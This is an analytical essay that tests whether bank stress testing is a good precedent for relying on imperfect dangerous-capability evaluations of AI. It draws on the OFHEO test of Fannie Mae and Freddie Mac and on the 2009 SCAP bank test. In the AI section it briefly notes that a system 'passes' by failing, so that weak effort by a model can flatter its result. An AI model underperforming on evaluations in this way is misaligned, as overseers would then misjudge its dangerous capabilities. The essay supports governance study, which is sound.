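# Bank stress tests as a precedent for relying on imperfect AI capability tests

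## What a bank stress test is, and the argument drawn from it

A bank stress test estimates how a bank would fare in a hypothetical downturn, usually a deep recession in which unemployment jumps and asset prices fall. Since 2009, bank supervisors, the public authorities that oversee bank safety, have run these tests on large banks in the United States and Europe. Supervisors admit that the tests are imperfect. The results depend on models that may be wrong, banks have found ways to improve their results without becoming safer, and some banks have failed soon after passing. Supervisors keep running the tests because they believe the tests have made banks hold more capital and manage their risks better.

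Companies that build advanced AI systems also rely on imperfect tests. They check whether a system can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they base their choice of safeguards partly on the results. If flawed tests did some good in banking, perhaps they can do some good in AI. How well the comparison holds depends on what a bank stress test measures and what happens to a bank that does badly.

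### Capital

A bank pays for its loans and other assets partly with borrowed money, mostly from depositors, and partly with equity, the money that belongs to its shareholders. When a borrower defaults, the loss comes out of equity first, and depositors and other creditors lose money only once the equity is gone. Kathryn Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study for Microsoft, defines a bank's capital as "the amount of equity it uses to fund its operations". A bank with more capital has therefore borrowed less against the same assets, and does not necessarily hold more cash.

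Supervisors weight each of a bank's assets by its assumed riskiness, so a loan to a struggling property developer counts for more than a government bond of the same size. The total is called risk-weighted assets. The capital ratio, or CET1 ("common equity tier 1") ratio, is common equity divided by risk-weighted assets. The US Federal Reserve (2026) put the combined ratio for the 32 banks in its latest stress test at 12.8% at the end of 2025.

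That figure describes a single day. It doesn't directly show how much of the equity would be left after two bad years, which is what matters to a depositor. The first big US stress test, in 2009, added a forward-looking analysis. Feldberg (2024), who was a Federal Reserve analyst at the time of the test, told Congress that supervisors had until then relied on "point-in-time analysis" of balance sheets and risk management.

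### The test, step by step

The supervisor first writes a scenario. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2026 is a global recession with heavy stress in commercial property, housing and corporate debt. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) recommends scenarios that run for three years in quarterly steps, which is long enough for losses and revenues to develop in their different ways but short enough for the forecasts to remain usable.

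Each bank then gives the supervisor data on its finances and risks, mostly through reports it already files. The supervisor puts the scenario and the data into its own set of equations, called the supervisory model, to project the bank's losses and revenues for each quarter. One equation might relate the share of mortgages that default to the unemployment rate and the fall in house prices. The supervisor then uses the projections to calculate the bank's equity and capital ratio in each quarter. The lowest ratio matters most, because a bank could fail at that point even if its capital would have recovered later.

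Take a bank with risk-weighted assets of 1,000 and equity of 120, so a capital ratio of 12%. Under the scenario it loses 60 on its loans and securities and earns 25 in revenue after running costs. Ignoring tax, and holding risk-weighted assets fixed:

$$\frac{120 - 60 + 25}{1{,}000} = \frac{85}{1{,}000} = 8.5\%$$

International rules set a minimum of 4.5%, so this bank stays well above it. The margin for error depends on which part of the model is wrong. If revenue holds at 25, losses would have to reach 100, two thirds more than the model projected, before the ratio fell to 4.5%. But a recession bad enough to raise losses will probably cut revenue as well, and if revenue fell to nothing, losses of 75, only a quarter above the projection, would bring the ratio down to 4.5%. Growth in risk-weighted assets would also lower the ratio. If they had grown to 1,100 during the downturn, the projected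 losses and revenue would have left the bank at 7.7%.

Finally, if the projected ratio is too low, the regulator usually makes the bank build up capital by forgoing dividends or share buybacks, Judge explains. The result affects large US banks even when they pass, because the projected fall (3.5 percentage points in the example) is used to set an extra capital requirement, the stress capital buffer. The American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing and the Significance of Opening Scenarios* describes that buffer as the way a measured vulnerability becomes a binding requirement on the individual bank. So the US test has a graded result, with different requirements for a bank that passes narrowly and one that passes easily.

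### Who holds the pencil

Besides the supervisor's tests described above, banks must run their own, with their own models. The supervisor tests every bank by the same method, so the results are comparable. A bank's own test draws on closer knowledge of its business, and Judge notes that it also helps the supervisor see how good the bank's risk management is. The drawback is that the bank has an interest in a flattering result.

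In 2011 Bill Dudley, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gave a reason for not relying on the supervisor's test alone. *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, an article on the risk-management site Risk.net (DFAST is one name for the US test), recalls his comparison with a parent who shows a child how to solve every homework problem and never finds out whether the child can do the work unaided. In 2013 Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chair, worried about a "model monoculture", in which banks copy the supervisor's method and stop building models suited to their own risks. The Systemic Risk Centre advises running both tests at the same time, with separate models.

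### Tests of dangerous capabilities in AI

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would enable serious harm, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Some evaluations ask the system expert-level questions, and others give it tools and a task to complete. In "human uplift" studies, experimenters measure how much better people do at a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with the system's help. The results are used to judge whether a system has reached a capability threshold, the level at which a developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published policies built around such evaluations. Unlike a bank, which passes a stress test by showing strength, an AI system "passes" by failing at the task, so a weak effort by the tester or the system makes the result look better.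 There is also no agreed unit, comparable to a bank's capital ratio, for measuring how far a system is from the threshold.

### The argument from precedent

The case for relying on such evaluations by analogy with the bank tests has five premises:

1. Supervisors knew that the bank tests were flawed.
2. They used them anyway, with consequences attached to the results.
3. The tests improved banks' conduct.
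4. No better instrument was ready.
5. AI capability tests are in the same position.

The conclusion is that developers and governments may reasonably rely on AI capability tests now, with consequences attached, while the flaws remain.

The argument relies on discipline, meaning the effect that being tested has on a firm's conduct, and does not require the tests to be accurate. That makes it harder to refute than a claim that the tests are reliable, and a list of false passes (passes given to banks that had the weakness in question) does not defeat it. But the benefit of better conduct must still outweigh the harm done when people trust false passes, and none of the five premises covers that.

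The precedent holds only if supervisors knew the tests were flawed while they were using them, and only statements from that time can establish this. Criticism made after a failure cannot, because supervisors may have mistakenly trusted the results until then. Tarullo (2024), a former Federal Reserve governor, quotes a 2019 warning by Jerome Powell, then the chair, that tests which do not evolve "risk becoming a compliance exercise, breeding complacency from both supervisors and banks". This is some evidence, but Powell was warning about what the tests might become, not admitting that their current results were unreliable. Outsiders have been blunter. After all 32 banks passed in 2026, American Banker's column *Stress testing the stress tests* likened the result to a class in which every student gets an A. But the result is weak evidence either way, since every bank might pass because the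 test was easy or because a hard test had driven them to prepare.

Documented evidence supports the premise that stress tests are **used with consequences**. A rule links results to penalties, and some banks that did badly had to stop paying their shareholders. The premise would fail if supervisors had waived the penalties, or had softened the scenario whenever an important bank was about to do badly.

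The argument depends most on the premise that stress tests improved banks' conduct, which is also the hardest premise to prove. According to the Federal Reserve, the banks in its test substantially increased their capital in the years just after the crisis, and their combined capital ratio remains close to its level over the past decade, though it slipped from 13.2% to 12.8% during 2025. But stricter international capital rules arrived in the same period, and bankers who had just lived through 2008 had their own reasons for caution, so the increase alone doesn't show that the tests caused it. A comparison of tested banks with similar untested ones would be better evidence, as would a case of a bank changing a particular practice because the test exposed it. The American Action Forum makes the second kind of claim in general terms, saying that preparing for the test forces a bank to work through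 a severe scenario and can reveal weaknesses that daily risk management misses. This is plausible, but the Forum doesn't measure how often it happens. Evidence that banks had merely timed their dividends around the test, or moved risk to areas the model did not cover, would count against the premise.

**No better instrument.** This premise has to mean that stress tests added something the alternatives could not supply, because supervisors did have other instruments. Tarullo names two that preceded the tests, fixed capital requirements and the banks' internal models, and says that stress testing promised to track each bank's risks more closely than either. Feldberg is more modest, presenting the tests as a supplement to older supervision and one part of a wider toolkit. People who favour decoupling, which would set capital requirements by fixed rule and keep stress tests only for gathering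 information, in effect reject the premise. They could prove their case by showing that a simple rule would have produced equally strong banks at less cost.

**The same position.** The last premise, that AI tests are in the same position as bank stress tests, combines four claims, one for each earlier premise. AI tests must have known flaws, have consequences, improve developers' conduct and have no better alternative. Few people dispute the first claim, but all four need evidence about AI, which the record of bank stress tests can't provide. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on what a system can do, reliably forecast the capabilities of future systems or robustly assess the risks from autonomous ones, and that they should therefore not be the main means of keeping AI safe. Bank tests don't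 set an upper bound on losses either, because they don't cover scenarios worse than the one chosen. AI testers still have less to work from, because a supervisor can ask for a list of a bank's loans but nobody has a list of what an AI system can do.

### Who has made the comparison

After the bank failures of 2023, Nathan Barnard wrote a case study of bank stress tests for the Effective Altruism Forum, in response to a call for case studies that might inform AI regulation. A few weeks later, he discussed it with Aaron, the host of the podcast Pigeon Hour. He described the analogy with AI as "not terribly weak" but would not call it much stronger than that. He thought the case study was useful mainly for seeing how complex regulation works in practice.

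Barnard was encouraged that central banks had managed to constrain some of the most powerful firms in the world. He attributed this largely to their technical staff and their independence from government, and he thought AI regulation could use institutions built the same way. He also credited secrecy, because banks did not know the supervisors' models and the scenarios changed from year to year. He recommended that AI developers likewise not know the details of the evaluations they will face. The Federal Reserve has since opened up its models, which weakens that part of the precedent. Barnard was also struck that no race to the bottom had followed. The major central banks all adopted demanding tests, even though banks do move business to places with lighter rules.

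Good financial regulation mostly came after a crisis, which left him more worried about an AI catastrophe that comes without warning. He was most troubled by the comparison with credit rating agencies, private firms that took payment from the banks whose securities they rated and helped design those securities. He saw a similar danger in AI developers paying their own auditors or knowing the tests in advance.

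Aaron doubted that the political process would produce good AI rules at all. He was also surprised that banks had not gamed the tests more, given how much they stood to gain, and suggested that heavy gaming would have led to more financial crises. Barnard told him not to infer much from the number of crises, because large ones are rare whatever supervisors do. Barnard gave more weight to interviews in which bankers described the tests as more than a box-ticking exercise, and to cases in which large banks had to halt payouts. That is sensible, but it means his case rests on the tests' consequences for banks and on what bankers report, with little direct evidence that the system became safer.

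Judge focuses more on the conditions under which a test works. She counts stress testing among the most important regulatory innovations from the 2008 crisis, and says its benefits and difficulties vary with circumstances. Her main example is the 2009 test, which could be rigorous because public money was available to any bank it found short of capital. In her account, a test's usefulness depends partly on what the authorities can do about a bad result, which improving the model won't change.

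Her study was one of eight that Microsoft commissioned from specialists in fields such as aviation, medicines and nuclear energy. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* summarizes the lessons and groups bank stress testing with cybersecurity, as fields where testing may serve more to produce useful information about risk than to trigger enforcement. This description fits some bank tests but fits the US one poorly, which Tarullo values because it sets minimum capital requirements for large banks. A reader who relied on Microsoft's summary would miss these consequences, and with them much of the discipline. Microsoft also cautions that no analogy fits AI perfectly, and looks to genome editing and nanoscience for lessons about technologies whose risks vary with their use.

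The most detailed attempt to carry bank regulation over to AI is by Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. ("Macro-prudential" rules look after the whole financial system, where ordinary supervision looks after each bank.) Mehta's concern is the systems that AI companies use internally, and the proposal is for safeguards that tighten automatically with risk, as capital requirements do. In place of risk-weighted assets it has "effective compute-at-risk", which for a model $m$ is

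$$\mathrm{ECAR}(m) = C(m)\cdot A(m)\cdot R(m)$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation that went into training, $A$ is the model's autonomy and $R$ its reach into other systems, the last two on a scale from 0 to 1. A very capable model in complete isolation would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a floor under $R$ for models above a certain capability. A second measure counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, and discounts them for lack of independence and lack of access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 100 hours by a fully independent tester with full access to the model's internals count as 100, and 100 hours through the ordinary public interface count as 20. A third scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Poor scores bring larger "buffers", which here are restrictions and further checks: network isolation, limits on tools, slower deployment,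 more audits. Under this scheme a developer cannot escape the safeguards by testing less, because too little testing itself raises the requirement.

Mehta also acknowledges that the analogy has limits. A bank's equity is its assets minus its debts, which auditors can check, but no such formula defines an AI system's capability. Investors and lenders continuously reprice a weak bank, and part of the pressure on a bank that does badly comes from its investors. Nobody reprices an AI developer's risk in this way, so developers lack this source of discipline. AI capabilities change in weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years, so AI supervisors have less time to think. A central bank can also lend to a bank whose buffers fail, but Mehta sees no equivalent remedy once a misaligned AI system has spread.

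Mehta uses these gaps to object that the whole proposal might give false assurance, because it could look rigorous, with its ratios and tiers, without the conditions that make them work in banking. The reply is that the scheme borrows the function of bank rules, not their form, and that pilot exercises are meant to calibrate its measures and, if necessary, refute them. This seems right as a defence of running a pilot, but it gives much less support to relying on the results today, which is what the argument from precedent is meant to justify.

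## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2002 to 2008: a published test that was never updated

The US had tried tying capital to a stress test before the 2009 test. From 2002 a small agency, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), ran one on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the centre of the American mortgage market. They are not banks, but they buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them, so they bear the loss when a homeowner defaults. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. Both passed the test every quarter for six years, and then the government had to rescue them. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the main part of the test to find out why it had given no warning.

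### How the test worked

Congress ordered the test in a 1992 law, and OFHEO took almost a decade to develop it. The test estimated how much capital each firm would need to get through ten bad years without running out. OFHEO then added 30% to cover bad management and operational failures.

The law fixed the interest-rate shocks. The yield on ten-year government bonds rose by 75% in one scenario and fell by half in the other, with the change generally capped at six percentage points (OFHEO, 2002). Each firm needed enough capital for whichever scenario hurt it more.

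For mortgage losses, the law required OFHEO to start from the worst regional experience it could find. OFHEO's *Risk-Based Capital* (2001), the final rule, used loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, of which 14.9% defaulted within ten years. The test assumed that house prices everywhere would change as they had from 1984 to 1993 in the census division that contains most of those states.

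A statistical model turned the scenario into defaults. For each loan and each quarter it gave a probability of default:

$$P(\text{default}) = \frac{e^{X\beta_D}}{1 + e^{X\beta_D} + e^{X\beta_P}}$$

Here $X$ stands for what OFHEO knew about the loan, such as its age, its size relative to the value of the house, and the chance that the borrower now owed more than the house was worth. The parameters $\beta_D$ and $\beta_P$ are the weights on these facts for predicting default and early repayment. OFHEO estimated the weights from a sample of mortgages made between 1979 and 1997.

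The test covered only mortgages that the firms already held or had contracted to take on. The law required this "no new business" assumption for the first four years, and in 2002 GAO, Congress's auditor, advised OFHEO to keep it. According to GAO's *OFHEO's Risk-Based Capital Stress Test*, dropping it would have meant specifying the type and quality of the mortgages the firms would acquire over the next ten years, and how they would fund them.

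OFHEO published all of this, including every equation and parameter, in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. American Banker's *OFHEO Planning Test For Its Rule on GSE Capital* (2001) gives the rule's length as 576 pages. Anyone with the right data could calculate how much capital a firm had to hold.

### Twenty-four passes

Both firms reported more capital than the test required in each of the 24 quarters from mid-2002 to mid-2008. However, OFHEO later made Fannie Mae correct its accounts, and the corrected figures put its capital in 2003 almost exactly at the requirement. On 6 September 2008 federal regulators judged both firms insolvent and put them into conservatorship, a form of government control. The Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

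People had believed the results. In 2002 the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded in the series *Fannie Mae Papers* that the firms' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the standard. In its rule, OFHEO described a test that "captures accurately and appropriately the risks" of their businesses. The argument from precedent depends on supervisors having known their tests were flawed while they were using them, but OFHEO began by claiming the opposite. It admitted the test's limits more plainly in a June 2008 Federal Register notice, calling the test a "stylized representation" of the firms' finances that did not capture every detail of their risks.

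Passing the test also mattered less than one might expect, because the law separately required each firm to hold capital of at least 2.5% of its assets plus 0.45% of the mortgages it guaranteed. Freddie Mac's requirement under the stress test stayed below 2% of its assets from 2003 to 2007, while its minimum, including a surcharge for accounting problems, ranged from 3% to 4.5%. The stress test was always the looser of the two rules, so it never forced either firm to hold more capital. As late as June 2008, Inside Mortgage Finance's *RBC to be More of an Issue, Especially for Freddie* (2008) described an amendment as bringing the test "a step closer to relevance".

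So the false passes did not directly lower anyone's capital, and any harm they did came from reassuring people. But the test can't have done much good either, at least through capital. The case doesn't clearly support setting capital by a fixed rule, because the two firms also met the stricter fixed minimum. They began 2008 with $71 billion of capital between them and used up $232 billion by the end of 2010.

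### Old parameters and a mild scenario

A stress test can fail because the model is wrong or because the scenario is too mild. To separate the two, Frame and colleagues fed OFHEO's model the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred. The remaining error was large and had to come from the model. Around the end of 2007, about 2% of the firms' 30-year fixed-rate mortgages defaulted over a two-year horizon, compared with the model's prediction of about 0.5%. Over the whole crisis, defaults were four to five times the prediction.

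The main reason was that OFHEO never re-estimated the parameters. In data from before 2000, a borrower whose loan exceeded 90% of the house's value was about four times as likely to default as one who had borrowed less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, the ratio was 16.

Frame and colleagues then re-estimated the model every quarter on the most recent seven years of data, which OFHEO could have done at the time. This alone cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half. They also added local unemployment, county-level house prices, credit scores and a marker for loans made without full proof of income, which improved the forecasts again. Nearly all of this further improvement came from unemployment and local house prices. Credit scores hardly changed the forecast of total defaults, but an earlier version of the study, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame,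 Gerardi and Willen, 2013), found that they helped predict which individual loans would default.

The scenario was also mild. House prices fell 11% from peak to trough, compared with almost 18% in the real bust. More oddly, prices in the scenario rose 2% over the first ten quarters, whereas real prices had fallen 9% by the same point. According to the paper, this is a fair criticism because young mortgages are especially likely to default, and the test gave them two and a half good years first. OFHEO's rule put the peak in defaults between the fourth and seventh years of a loan's life, so on its figures the gentle start mattered most for loans that were already a few years old.

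They are more forgiving about the 11%. A scenario severe enough to guarantee that neither firm could ever fail might require so much capital that the cost exceeded the benefit. The 18% national fall was also unprecedented in the house-price indices, and the credit rating agencies failed to predict it too. They think the gap between 11% and 18% explains why the firms failed despite the test, but they don't fault the test itself for it.

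That seems right, and the distinction is useful for judging other tests. If a firm fails in a downturn much worse than the scenario, the test may still have been correct about whether the firm would survive the scenario. This defence doesn't apply to OFHEO's model, because it missed most of the defaults even when given the true house prices.

### How much earlier a better test would have shown a shortfall

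The table shows when, according to the study, each version of the test would have put the firms' losses on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages above the 0.45% that the law already required them to hold against guarantees.

| Model | With OFHEO's house-price path | With the real path after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's, unchanged | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier than with OFHEO's path |
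| Re-estimated, with added variables | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

OFHEO's test would have given a warning in the same quarter that the firms collapsed. Updating the parameters moves the warning three quarters earlier. It also raises the estimated loss at the time of the rescue from 0.51% of the mortgages to 1.7%, and adding variables raises it to about 3.7%.

The largest gain, a warning two years ahead, requires combining the updated model, the added variables and the actual path of house prices, which nobody knew in 2006. OFHEO might have chosen an equally severe path without foreseeing the bust, but then the objection about cost applies. Simply keeping its model current could have given OFHEO somewhat less than a year's warning.

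These dates are estimates. The paper uses a commercial dataset rather than the firms' own loan records, though the dataset closely matched the firms' averages for the years that could be checked. The paper also leaves out some adjustments that OFHEO had made to its parameters, and it covers only one type of mortgage, which made up about 75% of the business. I would trust the order of the dates more than the exact quarters.

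Even the best version of the test implies that the firms could have survived the same bust with no capital at all if it had come two years earlier. The paper calls this implausible and attributes it to the assumption that the firms would take on no new business. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run at the start of 2006 could not have included them. As a result, the test projected hardly any losses until the housing market had begun to decline, and then the required capital rose sharply.

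A warning at that point would have been hard to act on. The firms would have had to raise a lot of equity quickly, charge more for guarantees, or buy fewer mortgages. Any of these would have made home loans harder to get in a falling market, and the paper acknowledges that this might have made the crisis worse.

### Did publication prevent the update?

OFHEO's reason for leaving the parameters unchanged is harder to establish. The 1992 law required it to seek public comment on the test, publish it, and make it specific enough for others to apply. OFHEO interpreted these requirements strictly. Its acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box", because the firms needed to anticipate their capital requirements and investors needed to evaluate the test.

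Frame and colleagues wrote in 2013 that it was unclear exactly why the test was never updated, but that publishing it had made changes difficult. Each change needed public notice, clearance from other agencies and republication, and any change that hurt Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac would bring political trouble. In their 2015 version, they likewise call the disclosure law a "potential reason".

That can't be the whole reason, because OFHEO amended the published rule several times. It made changes in March 2002, before the test counted, and issued technical amendments in December 2006. The last amendment is the most telling, because it corrected equations that recorded a profit when the firms foreclosed on certain mortgages. OFHEO proposed the correction in December 2007, allowed 90 days for comments, and issued a final rule in June 2008 (OFHEO, 2008), despite Fannie Mae's objection. Based on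 figures for the end of 2006, the correction raised Fannie Mae's requirement from $26.9 billion to $36.6 billion and Freddie Mac's from $15.3 billion to $20.7 billion.

So a published model could be changed in about seven months, even when the change raised the requirement by a third. At that pace, OFHEO could have updated its parameters several times between 2002 and 2008. Although the law fixed the interest-rate shocks, it gave OFHEO wide discretion over default rates.

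Both firms would still have met the corrected requirement, however, so the amendment did not hurt them, and it doesn't show that OFHEO could have pushed through a change that did. During the same consultation, the mortgage insurers' trade body asked OFHEO to distinguish subprime loans from safer ones. OFHEO welcomed this as a possible topic for future rules. Both firms were in conservatorship less than three months after the final rule took effect.

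The agency's political weakness probably matters at least as much as publication. OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and after OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounting, a provision in its 2005 budget withheld money until its director was replaced. OFHEO therefore had reason to avoid raising capital requirements whether or not its model was public. It could have re-estimated a secret model quietly, but the firms would still have noticed the higher requirement. With only one case, nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

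Frame and colleagues also argue that publication allowed gaming, because the firms could see which risks the model missed and take on more of them. That worry is central to the present dispute over whether the Federal Reserve should publish its models, but the evidence for it in this case is weak. In the paper's data, credit scores on new loans fell only slightly and loans grew only a little relative to house values. The firms also had little to gain from gaming a requirement that was already below their legal minimum. The 2015 version argues more convincingly that full disclosure turned the test into a compliance exercise and gave both OFHEO and the firms less reason to improve their own models.

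OFHEO could in principle have kept the test both public and up to date by publishing a procedure instead of a fixed set of numbers, such as a rule to re-estimate the parameters every year on the latest seven years of loans. Anyone with the data could still have applied the test. But at the time the loan records belonged to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and were not public, so outsiders could not have checked the new parameters.

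## The US test of 2009 and the public money behind it

Five months after rescuing Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the US government set out to test the country's largest banks. Ben Bernanke explained in a May 2009 speech that investors expected heavy losses on the banks' loans and were unusually unsure how heavy they would be (republished by the Bank for International Settlements, BIS 2009). The stress test, called the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP), aimed to reduce this uncertainty.

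SCAP covered the 19 American banking companies with more than $100 billion of assets, which together held two thirds of the banking system's assets. More than 150 supervisors, economists and analysts worked on it for about two months.

### How supervisors ran the test

*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), a Federal Reserve design paper dated 24 April, describes the supervisors' method. The baseline scenario mostly followed what professional forecasters expected that February. The "more adverse" scenario, which decided the results, was a deeper version of the same recession.

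| | 2009, baseline | 2009, more adverse | 2010, baseline | 2010, more adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −2.0% | −3.3% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Unemployment | 8.4% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 10.3% |
| House prices in ten big cities | −14% | −22% | −4% | −7% |

House prices in the adverse scenario fell by about 27% over two years, compared with 11% in the test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had passed. The supervisors still said this was not a worst case. Based on forecasters' past errors, they estimated a roughly 10% chance that unemployment would average at least 10.3% in 2010, the figure in the adverse scenario. By the time the supervisors published their paper, forecasters had raised their prediction from 8.8% to 9.3%, a third of the way to that figure.

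Supervisors required the five banks with the largest trading businesses to estimate what they would lose if prices moved again, all at once, as they had between June and December 2008. Judge sees this as an advantage of testing during a crisis, because supervisors could build the scenario from hardships the economy was already facing.

Each bank then estimated its own losses and revenue. The supervisors gave the banks a range of likely loss rates for each type of loan, such as 18 to 20% over two years for credit cards, and a bank needed strong evidence to go below the range. Teams of supervisors compared the 19 submissions with each other and with their own models, asked for more data, and adjusted the figures. Their final figures for credit cards were fairly close to the banks' estimates. Tarullo (2024), in *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing*, calls the exercise "fairly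 rudimentary" by today's standards, since the Federal Reserve now projects most losses with its own models.

Two weeks before the results came out, the supervisors warned in the published design paper that stress testing "is itself subject to considerable uncertainty", including over whether past relationships between the economy and bank losses would hold under stress. SCAP therefore fits the first premise of the argument from precedent, unlike OFHEO's test.

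### Ten banks short of capital

On 7 May the Federal Reserve published the results for each bank by name. Supervisors normally keep their examinations of banks confidential, but they thought publishing these results would do more to restore confidence. In the adverse scenario, the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion over two years. Their loan loss rate would reach 9.1%, higher than in the 1930s.

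To pass, a bank had to end 2010 with common equity of at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets and Tier 1 capital of at least 6%. Tier 1 is a broader measure that also counts preferred stock, which pays a set dividend and absorbs losses only after common equity. Nine banks passed. The other ten fell short, almost entirely in common equity. Citigroup, for example, had Tier 1 capital of 11.9% at the end of 2008 but common equity of only 2.3%, already below the 4% minimum before the scenario began.

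The ten banks needed $185 billion based on their accounts at the end of 2008. The supervisors then gave the banks credit for steps they had since taken or agreed to take to strengthen their capital, and for good first-quarter results, which cut the total to $74.6 billion. Citigroup accounted for $87 billion of the $110 billion reduction, largely through an offer to exchange preferred stock for common. Such an exchange makes existing investors the first to absorb losses but brings in no new money.

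The ten banks had a month to produce a plan and until 9 November to carry it out. On that day the Federal Reserve (2009) announced that nine had met their targets. Much of the capital did not come from new investors, so the common account that nine banks raised the money privately is only roughly right. The ten increased their common equity by more than $77 billion. About $39 billion came from issuing new shares and similar securities, $23 billion from converting existing preferred stock, and $9 billion from selling businesses and other assets.

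The tenth bank, GMAC, was the only one that could not find enough private money, so it got the money from the government. GMAC was formerly the car-loan arm of General Motors and was later renamed Ally Financial. It needed $11.5 billion, of which $9.1 billion had to be new capital. According to the trade magazine FI Showroom, the Treasury put in $3.5 billion in May, and a further $3.79 billion later brought GMAC up to its target. Tarullo writes that this money came from a programme for the car industry and not from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the $700 billion fund that Congress had created for the crisis. The Federal Reserve's announcement, however, describes the car programme as part of TARP.

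The other nine banks had good reason to avoid TARP money, which Tarullo notes came on fairly unattractive terms. He also notes that investors were already becoming more hopeful about banks when the results came out, though he thinks the results helped.

The nine banks that passed also had public help. By May the Treasury owned $216 billion of preferred stock in the 19 banks, which the supervisors counted towards the 6% target but not towards the 4% target for common equity.

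### What investors learned from the results

In *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010) examined whether publishing the results moved bank shares, which would not have happened if investors had already known everything in them. The three worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, so they were studying their own institution's work.

Their method starts from how each bank's shares normally move with the shares of other financial companies. The part of a day's return that this doesn't explain is the abnormal return:

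$$AR_{i,t} = R_{i,t} - (\hat\alpha_i + \hat\beta_i R_{m,t})$$

where $R_{i,t}$ is the return on bank $i$'s shares on day $t$, $R_{m,t}$ is the return on an index of financial shares, and $\hat\alpha_i$ and $\hat\beta_i$ describe the bank's usual relationship with the index between July 2006 and June 2007. They added up the abnormal returns over three trading days around four events. Their sample was the 18 tested banks with listed shares (all except GMAC), nine with a shortfall and nine without, and they compared these with the next 50 largest listed banks. The table gives simple averages.

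| Event in 2009 | Banks with a shortfall | Banks without | Next 50 banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test announced, 9–11 February | −1.2% | −1.3% | −4.3% |
| Government explains its plans, 23–25 February | 24.6% | 1.9% | −0.2% |
| Method published, 23–27 April | −3.9% | 3.2% | −5.4% |
| Results published, 6–8 May | 12.8% | 3.1% | 2.5% |

The biggest movement in bank shares came over three days in late February, ten weeks before the results. During those days the Treasury set out its terms for supplying capital, and Bernanke told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalise banks. Shares in the banks that later proved to have a shortfall gained 24.6%, while the others hardly moved. Investors therefore seem to have worked out for themselves which banks were weak.

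Investors still learned something from the results, since the shares of the banks with a shortfall rose by another 12.8%. Weighting the banks by market value lowers the two gains to 16.8% and 10.1%, which are still large. The shares rose despite the shortfalls because investors had feared worse. The consensus forecast for the total shortfall was between $100 billion and $200 billion.

Peristiani and colleagues also argue that investors learned the size of each bank's shortfall, but the evidence for this is weaker. They found no significant relationship between the size of the shortfall and the share-price reaction in May until they added each bank's February gain as a stand-in for the shortfall that investors had expected. With that adjustment, each extra 1% of assets in the shortfall was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points lower. Shortfalls at listed banks ranged from 0.2%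 to 1.8% of assets, so on this estimate their size explains a difference in returns of less than two percentage points between the banks with the largest and smallest shortfalls. The journal version, *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014), reaches the same conclusion.

Using 2006 and 2007 as the normal years may also exaggerate the gains. A bank that has lost most of its equity has much more debt relative to the value of its shares, so its shares swing more with the market than before. If financial shares rallied during one of the events, part of the weak banks' extra rise would look abnormal even though their higher debt caused it.

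Credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's default, give a second measure because their price rises when default looks more likely. Peristiani and colleagues had prices for 15 of the banks. In late February, the annual cost of insuring the debt of banks with a shortfall fell by between 0.29 and 0.45 percentage points relative to the other tested banks. It fell by a further 0.59 points when the results came out. Peristiani and colleagues attribute part of the February fall to Bernanke's assurance about nationalisation, because they think the Treasury's terms mattered mainly to shareholders, whose stakes new shares would dilute. But the terms could also have reassured lenders, since extra capital protects them too. On either explanation, the February fall was a response to what the government promised to do for weak banks.

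### Why the public money mattered

Publishing a bad stress test result can cause a bank to fail. Lenders who learn that the bank is short of capital may refuse to renew their loans, and investors may refuse to buy its new shares because their money would cover losses that others would otherwise bear. The bank then cannot raise the capital the supervisor says it needs. A supervisor who expects this has reason to choose a milder scenario or keep the worst results private.

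When a supervisor publishes a bank's capital shortfall, a backstop gives the bank a way to fill it. Lenders then have less reason to run, so the supervisor can risk being strict. This is why Judge emphasizes the TARP money so much.

The backstop also affects how informative a pass is. Suppose that 50 banks in a hypothetical group of 100 are weak, and that a test correctly identifies 40 of them and passes everyone else. If the supervisor publishes every result, 60 banks pass, and 10 of those, or one in six, are weak. If the supervisor has no backstop and dares to publish only 10 of the 40 failures, 90 banks pass, and 40 of those, or almost half, are weak. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, investors learn very little from a pass, and sound banks lose the benefit of having passed. European supervisors faced this problem when they later ran tests without a common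 backstop.

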